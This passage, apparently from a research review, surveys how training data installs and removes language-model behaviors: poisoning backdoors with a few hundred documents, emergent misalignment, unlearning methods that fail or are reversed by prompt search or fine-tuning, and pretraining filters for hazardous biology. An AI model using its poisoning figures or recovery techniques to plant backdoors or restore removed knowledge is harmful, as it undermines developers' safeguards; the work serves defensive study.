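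Every training set contained 970 examples. Under the inoculation prompt, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 4.3 percent of general questions before training, 6.7 percent after training on cheating examples alone and 15.7 percent after training on the mixture. Under the ordinary assistant prompt, the model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to 4.5 percent, so testing without the inoculation prompt would have revealed nothing unusual.

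These figures are averages of the highest rate that each of three runs reached during training, so they are somewhat higher than a developer would see in a typical finished model. This does not explain the difference between the training sets, because the researchers treated them all the same way.

The clean examples had the most effect when they closely resembled the bad ones. The researchers tried several public datasets in place of the model's own answers, again with 20 percent cheating examples. General instructions gave a misalignment rate of 9.7 percent, and programming instructions gave 8.8 percent. Math word problems gave 6.0 percent, no higher than cheating examples alone.

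Homeopathic learning can occur without hidden signals from a teacher model. In another experiment, the bad examples were 600 requests from a user named Michael, answered with bird names that went out of use after the 19th century. Qwen3-8B then answered Michael's general questions in a 19th-century manner 8.1 percent of the time. After the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use, the rate rose to 71.9 percent. They found that the model grading these answers was lenient, but the rate stayed low for users with other names.

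The effect even appeared in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. The network then classified 9.8 percent of patched images of other digits as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, that share rose to 60.5 percent. Adding the same number of correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2 percent. All the runs had the same number of updates, so longer training did not cause the difference.

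### A regression model of homeopathic learning

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. In the German experiment, every poisoned example contains both a task (continuing a list of numbers) and a trigger (the name Michael). Training could link the German-speaking trait to either one. Let *t* be the strength of the link to the task and *g* the strength of the link to the trigger, on a scale where the two must add up to 1 to fit the poisoned examples perfectly. Leaving out random noise, training chooses the values that minimize

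$$
n_p(1-t-g)^2 + a\,t^2 + c\,g^2 + q\,n_c\,t^2
$$

The first term is the error on the *n_p* poisoned examples. The next two are penalties for moving away from the original model. The researchers assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*, because the task is a far more prominent part of the input than a single name, and a small adjustment to how the model treats it has a large effect. The last term is the error on the *n_c* clean examples, which contain the task but not the trait. The number *q* measures how closely they resemble the poisoned examples, from 0 for unrelated text to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. Setting the derivatives with respect to *t* and *g* to zero gives

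$$
g = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}
$$

An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so only *g* affects the answer. The researchers use illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, the two fractions in the denominator are 1,500/5,000 = 0.3 and 1,500/50 = 30, so *g* is 1/31.3, or about 0.03. Almost all of the trait becomes tied to the number task, so it barely shows in answers to ordinary questions. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, the second fraction falls to 0.015 and *g* rises to 1/1.315, or 0.76.

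| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Link to task, *t* | Link to trigger, *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 unrelated | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 matching | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 matching | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 100,000 matching | Below 0.01 | 0.06 |

The clean examples increase the error from linking the trait to the task, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The last row shows why the attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. With only 100, the penalty for linking the trait to the name is larger than the error from leaving out that link.

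The real experiments follow this pattern in several ways. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the models did not answer in German in any of nine settings. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions also prevented the backdoor. The researchers then looked inside two trained models. The model trained only on poisoned lists had shifted slightly toward German for every name, but too little to change its answers. The model trained on the mixture had shifted about six times as far for Michael and very little for other names.

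The formula is less reliable as a guide to amounts. The researchers chose its constants for illustration, so the close match between 0.76 and the 72 percent of German answers in the experiment is not evidence for the formula. For a training set of fixed size with perfectly matching clean data, the formula predicts the strongest backdoor when half of the examples are poisoned. In the German experiment, the backdoor was strongest when 30 percent were poisoned, though this percentage varied when the researchers repeated the test. The formula also can't explain why 50,000 poisoned lists taught another model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer Michael in German without any clean data.

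In this model, good examples directly weaken a backdoor only if they include its trigger, which the clean examples lack. The formula also extends to examples that contain both the task and the name but not the trait. Adding 5,000 of these, about as many as there are poisoned examples, to the mixture with 100,000 clean examples would cut *g* nearly in half, from 0.76 to about 0.43.

Clean data without the trigger can still remove a behavior from ordinary prompts. In a further test by Clarke and colleagues, training on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice made Qwen3-8B give misaligned answers 19 to 25 percent of the time. Adding 30,000 general instructions to the training set lowered this to between 3.4 and 6.4 percent, close to the original model's 4.8 percent. When the bad examples included an instruction to be malicious, the same clean data again kept the rate low on ordinary prompts,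 but the rate was 49 to 54 percent on prompts that included the instruction.

### Adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining

All of these additions came during fine-tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents much earlier to influence how a model expects an AI system to behave. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, and the researchers suspected that models learn to behave the same way.

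They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. One received this data unchanged. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, using lists of blocked words, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The other two received the unfiltered data plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total. These documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model, and systems behaving well for the other.

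Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered a good and a bad course of action. The researchers based 2,671 of them on articles and similar sources, and generated thousands of synthetic documents about the situation in each one. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

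| Training data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1 percent new documents did more than filtering, which removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining data and 7.9 percent of the mid-training data. Doing both worked about as well as adding the documents alone. The filter removed neutral and favorable discussion of AI along with the bad examples, so a more selective one might have done better.

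The result for textbook questions is more convincing, because the added documents had effectively given the model the answers to the other questions. A model choosing at random would pick the bad action half the time, so the starting rate of 45 percent may reflect the lack of a clear preference more than a tendency to misbehave. If so, the documents mostly installed a new disposition rather than removing an old one.

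The effect survived post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9 percent of the time on the article questions, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on unchanged data. Documents about badly behaved AI had no such lasting effect when the researchers spread them throughout pretraining. After post-training, the model trained on them chose the bad action less often than the model trained on unchanged data.

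Tice and colleagues also tested adding the documents late, by training the finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic. After post-training, this model chose the bad action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent in the same test for the model trained on ten times as much synthetic text throughout its training. A developer could therefore add the documents to an existing base model. Even this smaller amount was about 680,000 documents of average length, so the set was small only relative to the rest of the corpus.

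The additions lowered average scores on seven standard ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers could afford only one pretraining run for each dataset, so it is hard to tell how much of that difference is due to chance. The differences in which actions the models chose were much larger and are less likely to be due to chance, but answers to multiple-choice questions may not be a good predictor of what a model would do as an agent.

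Training on documents about well-behaved AI also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned them on narrow bad examples.

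## Unlearning after training and filtering before it

New examples teach a model what to do in place of an unwanted behavior, whereas unlearning starts from the unwanted examples themselves. The usual procedure needs a forget set, which holds what the model should lose, and a retain set of other material, which protects everything else. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, write the goal as finding the parameters *θ* that minimize

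$$
\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\ell_f(y \mid x;\theta)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\left[\ell_r(y \mid x;\theta)\right]
$$

Here *D_f* is the forget set, *D_r* is the retain set, and each 𝔼 is an average over the inputs *x* and responses *y* in a set. The forget loss *ℓ_f* falls as the model moves away from the forget set. The retain loss *ℓ_r* rises if the model gets worse on the retain set, and *λ* sets the balance between the two.

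Unlearning methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, making the unwanted responses less and less likely, and can ruin the model if run for too long. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes them less likely but keeps the model closer to the original. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set toward random values.

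Developers can also plan ahead so that exact deletion requires less retraining. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* describes SISA, a scheme that divides the training data into parts and saves copies of the model trained on different parts. To delete an example, the developer resumes training from a copy that was not trained on it. This guarantees deletion, but it can't be applied to a model that has already been trained without SISA.

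### Poison that the developer has already found

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods, using the complete list of poisoned examples as the forget set. Each method could use up to 10 percent of the original training compute, which would be a generous budget for a large model.

For the language test, they fine-tuned the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 to label 25,000 film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced the correct label with a planted answer in the 355 reviews that mention "Disney". None of the methods they applied to this backdoor matched a model retrained without the poison. Further training on the clean reviews did little to weaken the backdoor. Retraining only the last few layers from scratch also failed, and the researchers suspect this retraining badly damaged the model's ability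 to generate text.

Unlearning worked better against poisoning that lowered overall accuracy. In an image classifier, 750 poisoned pictures lowered accuracy to 81.7 percent. Ten more passes over the clean pictures raised it to 87.7 percent, close to the 89.2 percent of a retrained model. Gradient ascent reduced the same classifier to random guessing.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also hid random noise in some training pictures and measured how strongly the model still depended on it after unlearning. In one example, the measure fell only from 0.35 to 0.23, where 0 means no trace remains. Most of the methods had appeared to work on a standard test, which uses the model's loss to guess whether it trained on a given picture.

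They propose two reasons for these failures. Poison may move the parameters further than ordinary examples do, so undoing it takes more updates than the budget allows. It may also move them in a direction that clean data hardly affects. A linear model shows how this can happen. If the model predicts *w* · *x* for an input *x* with the correct answer *y*, the gradient of the squared error is

$$
\nabla_w \tfrac{1}{2}(w \cdot x - y)^2 = (w \cdot x - y)\,x
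$$

Every update is therefore a multiple of some input. If one entry of *x* records whether the trigger is present, that entry is zero in all the clean data, so clean training never changes its weight. The researchers found nearly perpendicular directions in a simple linear regression. A large language model does not separate its inputs so neatly, and training on 100,000 clean examples nearly removed the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Llama.

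This explanation suggests that the defender's data should include the trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026) tried this on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They planted four kinds of backdoor, which changed the output's language, sentiment or capitalization, or produced a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary web texts with the trigger inserted and the original continuation unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger.

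Twenty updates were enough to suppress the targeted backdoor. Each update used 1,024 texts, 1 percent of which contained the trigger, so removal took about 200 texts with the trigger. Installing each backdoor had taken 50 updates at the same rate, or about 500 poisoned texts. The same amount of training without the trigger had no effect on the backdoors. Removal took fewer texts with the trigger than installation did, but the researchers knew the trigger, and no ordinary text supported the behavior. They call the procedure unlearning, although it works by adding counterexamples.

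Removing one backdoor sometimes suppressed others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training against the German trigger also disabled the French one. The fixed-sentence backdoors, which made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", survived the removal of the other kinds almost unchanged. Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant and then remove their own backdoors in the hope of disabling an attacker's. This could fail if the attacker's backdoor is of the kind that survives.

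Other recent results also depend on how much the defender knows. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) trains a poisoned language model to output its own trigger, then uses that trigger for unlearning. Unlearning with accurate triggers greatly weakened the backdoors and did little harm to the model. With triggers from a less successful version of the method, attack success rates on five backdoors remained between 39 and 100 percent. In image models, *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) reports that attack success fell from 100 percent to about 2 percent, while accuracy fell by 3 to 18 percentage points.

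According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing unlearning methods get much worse when the forget set contains less than 80 percent of the manipulated data. Even full retraining can then fail, because it still uses the examples the defender didn't find. If an attacker planted 2,000 documents and a search found 80 percent of them, the remaining 400 would still be more than the 250 that installed the gibberish backdoor.

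### When the forget set is only a sample

For most behaviors, nobody can list every document responsible. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers have used "unlearning" for two different goals. Let *D* be the training set, *S* the forget set and *S*^full all the examples in *D* that represent a behavior. In their terms, untraining should produce a model like one trained on *D* without *S*, while unlearning should produce a model like one trained on *D* without *S*^full, even though the method sees only *S*.

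For a backdoor, the two goals are the same if the defender has found all the poisoned examples. They differ for a habit such as validating feelings, because a model can learn it from examples outside *S*. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to specify *S*^full in practice. Olmo 3 is an extreme case, because it picked up habits from coding problems alone.

A small forget set might be enough if the unlearning method can generalize from a sample. Pal and colleagues tested this on knowledge, with a standard set of multiple-choice questions about potentially hazardous biology. They applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, an open model, using either the full forget set or a random part of it. The table shows the model's accuracy on those questions, on the same questions after an automated search for prompts that bring the knowledge back, and on a general knowledge exam. Random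 guessing would give 25 percent accuracy on the biology questions.

| Forget set used | Biology questions | Biology questions after prompt search | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | – | 58.5% |
| All | 30.5% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| Random 10 percent | 27.6% | 46.6% | 56.7% |
| Random 5 percent | 28.0% | 48.7% | 56.7% |

Five percent of the forget set worked as well as all of it, and choosing the documents by more sophisticated methods was little better than choosing them at random. The usual version of RMU uses only 600 of about 25,000 available articles, so 5 percent would be about 30 documents, or about 1,250 if the researchers started from the whole collection. The smaller sets needed more passes, with a 1 percent sample taking more than 70, so using fewer documents doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of training.

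In every case, changing only the prompt restored more than half of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the models still had much of the knowledge. Pal and colleagues also found that training on only a list of keywords from the forget set produced most of the unlearning effect. When they gave the altered models the beginning of a biology text, the models continued it with gibberish. The training had apparently taught the models to fail when certain words appeared, which takes far fewer documents than erasing their knowledge of a field of biology would.

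Small forget sets may also make unlearning easier to reverse. After NPO, fine-tuning on unrelated material brought back some of the biology knowledge, and in some tests it returned faster and more fully in models trained with a small forget set. The researchers suspect that the documents in current forget sets are highly redundant, and that a more varied set would be harder to shrink.

### Recoverable or destructive

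Experiments with other methods and subjects have found similar problems. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on three language models. Rewording questions to emphasize their most important words recovered an average of 51 percent of the supposedly forgotten answers about news articles and 31 percent of those about the Harry Potter books. More aggressive unlearning damaged unrelated abilities because it penalized every word in the forget set, including common ones. The researchers conclude that reliable unlearning would have to fall in a narrow range between these two failures.

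Better training data can widen that range. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small Llama model forget 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, while a reverse question gives the number of seconds and asks for the shuttle's name. The researchers compared an earlier dataset with a new one that included reverse questions and many facts the model should keep. The table shows the share of facts the model still revealed.

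| Method | Earlier data, direct | Earlier data, reverse | New data, direct | New data, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 8% | 96% |

With the earlier data, NPO and RMU seemed to work until someone asked the question the other way around. The new data fixed this for NPO but not for RMU. Some of the improvement reflects training on the same type of question, but NPO also revealed less when the test included indirect questions, which neither training set contained. The retain examples also mattered, since most of the models trained on the earlier data could no longer answer a question about the letters in the word "Challenger".

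Peleg and colleagues also developed a method that teaches the model to say it cannot verify the information. After training on the new data, the model revealed none of the 25 facts and kept nearly all of the other knowledge tested. This is useful for keeping the facts out of the output, but a model can learn to decline a question without losing the answer.

A stricter test compares the activations of an unlearned model with those of models that were never trained on the data. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, ran this test on image classifiers, which can be retrained many times with little compute. They trained ten models without one category of image and measured how similar other models' activations were to theirs, on a scale from 0 to 1. On images of the missing category, the retrained models scored 0.80 against each other. A model unlearned with a method called SCRUB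 scored only 0.52, even though its accuracy had fallen to zero on that category and had not suffered on the others. The original model, before unlearning, scored 0.58.

Many of the differences in activations were larger than those among the retrained models, and the unlearned models also recovered the category more quickly with a little more training. Different activations alone do not prove that an unlearned model still holds the information it was meant to lose, since two models can reach the same answers in different ways. No one has made the same comparison with ten retrained versions of a large language model, which would be extremely expensive.

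### Deep Ignorance: filtering before training

If knowledge is hard to remove from a trained model, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. They wanted the models to lack specialized, potentially dangerous biology knowledge, and tested for it with the same kind of questions as Pal and colleagues.

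The stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words. It removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the first stage and 9.36 percent in the second. Some of the remaining text was then repeated so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens. In the second stage, a weaker filter used a classifier to restore harmless documents and removed 4.96 percent. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

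The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because the wording of the options gives clues. Their general abilities did not measurably decline.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, but the gap between them and the unfiltered models persisted through 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. Methods that suppress knowledge after training had previously failed within a few hundred updates. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles undid one of those methods but did not raise the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that filtering had kept the models from learning the knowledge, whereas the other method had only hidden it.

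If the documents the filter removed were of average length, they contained about 47 billion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many as the 250 poisoned documents that installed a backdoor. This figure is an upper limit on the deletion needed, because the researchers deliberately removed too much rather than too little. No one has tested how much of that text the filter could have kept.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of target: a backdoor, which links a trigger to a simple response, and a field of biology, which contains thousands of separate facts. Installing the biology knowledge also took a lot of text, since 300 million tokens of concentrated text did not bring the filtered models up to the level of the unfiltered one.

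Success in filtering out knowledge also does not imply that filtering would remove a disposition. A model cannot easily guess an obscure technical fact that its training data never mentioned, but it can pick up a habit from documents about almost anything. When Tice and colleagues filtered out discussion of AI, bad choices became less common but did not disappear. The filtered biology models could also still use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them, so the filter had removed information but not the ability to reason about it.

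### Missing information and the speed of relearning

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that slow relearning does not prove that information is gone. Two models can give identical answers to every question, and contain equally little information about a subject, yet learn it at very different speeds, because the speed also depends on how the parameters produce those answers.

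They illustrate a related point with a model that has a single parameter, *θ*, which is also its output. It starts at zero. One unwanted example pulls it toward *Y*, which is either +1 or −1, and every other example pulls it toward zero. If *η* is the learning rate and *k* clean examples follow the unwanted one, the final value is

$$
\theta = \eta(1-\eta)^{k}\,Y
$$

With *η* = 0.1 and *k* = 50, the output is about 0.0005 or −0.0005, whereas a model trained without the unwanted example would end at exactly zero. The two models behave almost identically, but what the example was can still be read from the sign of *θ*. Clean training can therefore practically eliminate a behavior while preserving all the information that deleting the example would have removed.

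In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues retested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Under some conditions, the filtered model learned its training questions about as fast as the unfiltered one, and under others the unfiltered model was slower. Neither set of conditions changed what the models could do before the extra training. The researchers conclude that filtering may have caused little or none of the original gap in relearning.

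That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Each condition had only three runs of 293 updates, compared with up to 10,000 updates in the original study. Even in its fastest runs, the filtered model averaged somewhat lower on new questions than the unfiltered one. The retest does show that the number of updates needed to relearn something is an unreliable measure of how thoroughly a developer has removed it. It does not show that the filtered model had kept hidden knowledge, since the model still lacked that knowledge at the start.

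## Why adding and deleting are not mirror operations

The table collects experiments from the earlier sections. Where researchers did not look for the smallest number of documents that installs a behavior, the third column gives a number that was enough. Measures of success differ between rows.

| Behavior | Trigger | Documents to install | Removal tried | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
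| Replies in German, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 50 to 90 | Adding about 100 German questions with English answers | Success rate below 30% | Souly and colleagues |
| Four simple backdoors | Yes | About 500 | Adding about 200 ordinary texts with the trigger | Backdoor suppressed | Bouger and colleagues |
| Unwanted command from an agent | Yes | 250 failed, about 500,000 worked | Clean post-training | Command still appeared for 92.7% of prompts within 32 attempts | *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* |
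| False answers to factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B | No | About 60 per answer | Deleting 10 | False answer in 1% of responses | Jiao and colleagues |
| Misalignment from bad career advice | No | About 295 | Deleting 1,180 of 5,900 | Fell from about 45% to 40% | Paulo and colleagues |
| Misalignment from insecure code, GPT-4o | No | About 4,500 in a set of 6,000 | Adding about 140 good examples | 0.1% to 0.5% | *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* |
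| Validating feelings, Olmo 3 | No | Unknown | Deleting 2,500 of 25,000 | No better than random deletion | Rosser and Lee |
| Refusing harmful requests, Olmo 3 | No | About 6,250 | Deleting 2,500 of 25,000 | Clear drop | Rosser and Lee |
| Refusing harmful requests, OLMo2-7B | No | Unknown | Deleting 1,600 of 64,000 | Almost no change | Luo and colleagues |
| Refusing harmful requests, OLMo2-7B | No | Unknown | Rewriting the same 1,600 | Large drop | Luo and colleagues |
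| Doubting the date, Gemini 3 Flash | No | 734 | Deleting 734 of 10,000 | Almost no change | *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* |
| Doubting the date, Gemini 3 Flash | No | 734 | Replacing the same 734 responses | Doubt disappeared | *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* |
| Specialized biology knowledge | No | 300 million tokens fell short | Filtering out 8 to 9% of documents before training | Close to guessing | O'Brien and colleagues |

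The number of deletions does not explain whether they work. Ten deletions nearly eliminated a false answer, while 2,500 had no effect on the habit of validating feelings. Three other explanations do better, though each fits some of the rows poorly. Ordinary data may contain far more support for a behavior than the model needs to learn it, clean data may do little to counteract a planted behavior, and deletion does not teach the model what to do instead.

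### More support than the behavior needs

Suppose a model shows a behavior once it has trained on *k* supporting documents, and the corpus contains *K* such documents. Removing the behavior by deletion means deleting about *K* − *k* of them, because fewer than *k* must remain, whereas installing it with a corpus that has no supporting documents means adding *k*.

Under this argument, deletion involves more documents than addition only when the corpus contains more than about twice the number needed to produce the behavior. If an attacker planted exactly the number needed, deleting one document would be enough to remove the behavior.

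Ordinary training data could contain far more documents supporting a behavior than the model needs to learn it. Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 supporting documents and the behavior needs only 250. A filter that catches 99 percent of them leaves 10,000, which is 40 times the number needed. To leave fewer than 250, the filter must catch more than 99.975 percent. Deleting the behavior then means removing about 4,000 times as many documents as installing it would require adding. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) raises a similar concern, that models which learn efficiently might need only a few mislabeled examples to learn what the filter was meant to remove.

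Several rows of the table fit this explanation. The career advice dataset contained about 20 times as many bad examples as the behavior needed, so deleting a fifth of them did little. Refusal also fits, although it looks like an exception to the rule that filtering fails. Rosser and Lee may have removed every safety example in their sample, whereas Luo and colleagues probably left thousands in place. The two experiments also used different models and rankings, so the number of examples left may not be the only reason the results differed.

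However, the figure of 250 comes from a backdoor and may not apply to a disposition. An attacker writes each poisoned document to teach one specific response. An ordinary web page may encourage a habit only weakly, so the model might need tens of thousands of such pages to learn it. If it needed 20,000, the filter that left 10,000 would have prevented the habit.

A disposition may also depend on the share of supporting documents rather than their number, as the hidden preferences in *Phantom Transfer* did. Suppose the 1,000,000 documents make up 0.1 percent of a corpus of 1 billion, and the habit disappears below 0.01 percent. A filter then needs to catch only slightly more than 90 percent of them. Many dispositions probably have no sharp threshold and would weaken gradually as more of their supporting documents are removed.

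Validating feelings is the hardest case for the redundancy argument, because few examples mention feelings and deleting 2,500 examples should have been able to remove most of them. Coding problems may also support the habit, but this has to be tested separately, for example by training on them alone. Otherwise, any document left after a failed deletion could count as support, and the argument could never be proved wrong. Training on the coding problems alone does produce some of the habit, though less than training on the full mixture.

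The false answers, by contrast, nearly disappeared even though most of their supporting examples remained. Counting supporting documents is not enough to predict a deletion's effect, because the count leaves out documents that teach something else, in this case the true answers.

### Clean data without the trigger

A false answer to a factual question competes with the true one, but ordinary text contains no examples of how to respond to a nonsense phrase. Clean training therefore does little to weaken a link between that phrase and a planted response. This fits the experiments by Bouger and colleagues, in which ordinary texts suppressed a backdoor only if they contained the trigger.

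The lack of opposing examples could also explain why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. If clean documents neither strengthen nor weaken the link between the trigger and the behavior, adding a million of them lowers the poisoned share without changing the link. This is true in the regression model of homeopathic learning, where clean examples without the trigger never weaken the link.

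Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, studied a different model that is simple enough to solve exactly. It sorts inputs into two classes, labeled +1 and −1, according to the sign of

$$
f(x) = w^{\top}x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^{\top}x)^2 + c
$$

The input *x* is a list of numbers. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier with weights *w*, and *c* is a constant. The middle term is *β*/2 times the square of how far the input lies along a direction *u*, which makes the model a "quadratic neuron". The attacker takes a share *π* of the examples in the +1 class, adds a trigger of strength *α* to each and changes their labels to −1. Training then sets *w*, *β* and *c* to minimize the squared error.

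In the linear version, *β* is fixed at zero. The poisoned examples shift the weights along the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to *πα*. A new input with the trigger also lies a distance *α* along that direction, so its score changes in proportion to *πα*². If the poisoned share falls, the attacker can keep the same success rate only by making the trigger stronger.

In the other version, the model learns a feature, which means that *u* adapts to the data and comes to point along the trigger. Clean data alone would leave *β* at zero, because the squared term does not help to separate the two classes. Poison makes *β* grow in proportion to *πα*², and squaring the trigger contributes another factor of *α*². The score therefore changes in proportion to *πα*⁴. For a fixed success rate and a small poisoned share, the necessary trigger strengths are

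$$
\alpha_{\text{linear}} \propto \pi^{-1/2}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{feature}} \propto \pi^{-1/4}
$$

When the poisoned share falls 10,000-fold, the trigger must become 100 times stronger in the linear model but only 10 times stronger in the feature-learning model. Accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to *π*², so measuring it would give very little information about the attack.

Seddik and Seddik checked the formulas on simulated data and on data modeled on three image collections. On the data modeled on handwritten digits, with 1 percent of one class poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97 percent of the time with feature learning and 15 percent without it. They tested poisoned shares from 1 to 36 percent, so the 10,000-fold example is far outside that range. The exact solution also assumes that *u* is already aligned with the trigger. When they trained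 *u* as well, its overlap with the trigger reached 60 to 95 percent of the maximum.

They present the model as a possible mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned documents, but a constant number does not follow from it. With a trigger of fixed strength, success depends on *π* alone. The attacker must then poison a fixed share of the data, so the number of documents needed grows in proportion to the corpus. Between the smallest and largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, 250 documents went from one share of the training data to a share about 22 times smaller. By the formula, the trigger would have needed to be about 2.2 times stronger to compensate, yet the researchers used the same trigger throughout. It is also unclear what strength would mean for a phrase.

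The mismatch may come from how Seddik and Seddik's model treats clean data. Its clean inputs vary randomly along the trigger's direction, so relying on that direction causes errors on clean examples, and training on those examples therefore counteracts the backdoor. In the formulas, the necessary trigger strength is proportional to the size of this variation, although the paper's discussion describes the relationship the other way around. A phrase that never occurs in clean text is more like a direction with no variation. In that limit, any share of poisoned data, however small, would be enough. Corpus size would then no longer matter, but a single document could also install the backdoor, whereas 100 documents failed to do so in the pretraining experiment. A minimum number would have to come from something the model leaves out, such as the limited number of updates that poisoned documents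 can contribute to. Seddik and Seddik leave training on a finite number of examples to later work.

The lack of opposition also can't be the whole explanation in language models, since clean fine-tuning nearly removed the backdoor in Llama. In the agent experiment, the backdoor with a rare trigger was much weaker after post-training than the one with an ordinary trigger, although one would expect a rare trigger to be better protected from clean training. That comparison is not quite fair, because the ordinary trigger was part of the user's request, while the researchers inserted the rare one into an unrelated task.

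### What the model does after a deletion

Deleting examples does not teach the model how to act in the situations they covered. The model then does whatever its other training taught it, which may be the behavior the developer wanted to remove. Replacing the examples gives the model a different response to learn.

The Google DeepMind team calls one version of this idea "underspecification", in which the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. The team compares its method of swapping responses to a practice in interpretability research, where researchers often replace the activations in part of a network with those from another prompt, instead of setting them to zero, to find out what that part does.

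The date experiment suggests that pretraining is not the only source of this default. When fine-tuned without the prompts about dates, the same pretrained model doubted or accepted the date depending on who had written the rest of the fine-tuning data.

On this account, deletion is enough when the model's default behavior is what the developer wants. Goodfire's Olmo 2 model refused certain harmful requests before preference tuning but complied with them afterward, so deletion only had to preserve the earlier behavior. Llama 3.1 8B had already learned most of the true facts that the planted answers contradicted. When Rosser and Lee deleted refusals, their model behaved more like the earlier mid-trained model, which had refused less.

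After factual knowledge is deleted, a model defaults to either ignorance or whatever the remaining documents contain. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model retrained without certain facts may give plausible but wrong answers, but should still answer correctly if other documents contain those facts. A developer who wants the model to decline to answer in both cases would need to add that behavior, because deletion alone will not teach it.

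Deletion can also affect how easily a model learns the replacement behavior. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites earlier findings that removing toxic text makes a model less toxic but harder to train to respond well to toxic requests. Its own experiments filtered out knowledge token by token and had the opposite result, with the filtered models generalizing better from refusal training than an unfiltered model.

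Validating feelings is also hard to explain this way, because the deletion did not return the model to the weaker habit it had before fine-tuning. The rest of the fine-tuning data may have changed the default, as it did for dates, but nobody has identified which examples would have done so.

On the WildJailbreak test, Luo and colleagues weakened refusal almost as much by rewriting random responses as by rewriting the most relevant ones, so replacement does not always work by filling a specific gap. A strong new pattern can evidently spread from prompts that have little to do with the behavior.

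### Comparing the same kind of behavior

Part of the apparent difference between adding and deleting could be a difference between narrow behaviors with a trigger and broad habits without one.

Comparisons within one kind of behavior support this objection. The backdoors that Bouger and colleagues planted took fewer texts to remove than to install. Emergent misalignment is broad and needs no trigger, but in GPT-4o it also took far fewer examples to remove than to install, at least on the standard questions. A developer who knows its source can also prevent it by deleting that source. These removals relied on knowing the trigger or the kind of data responsible, or on a model that had recently behaved well.

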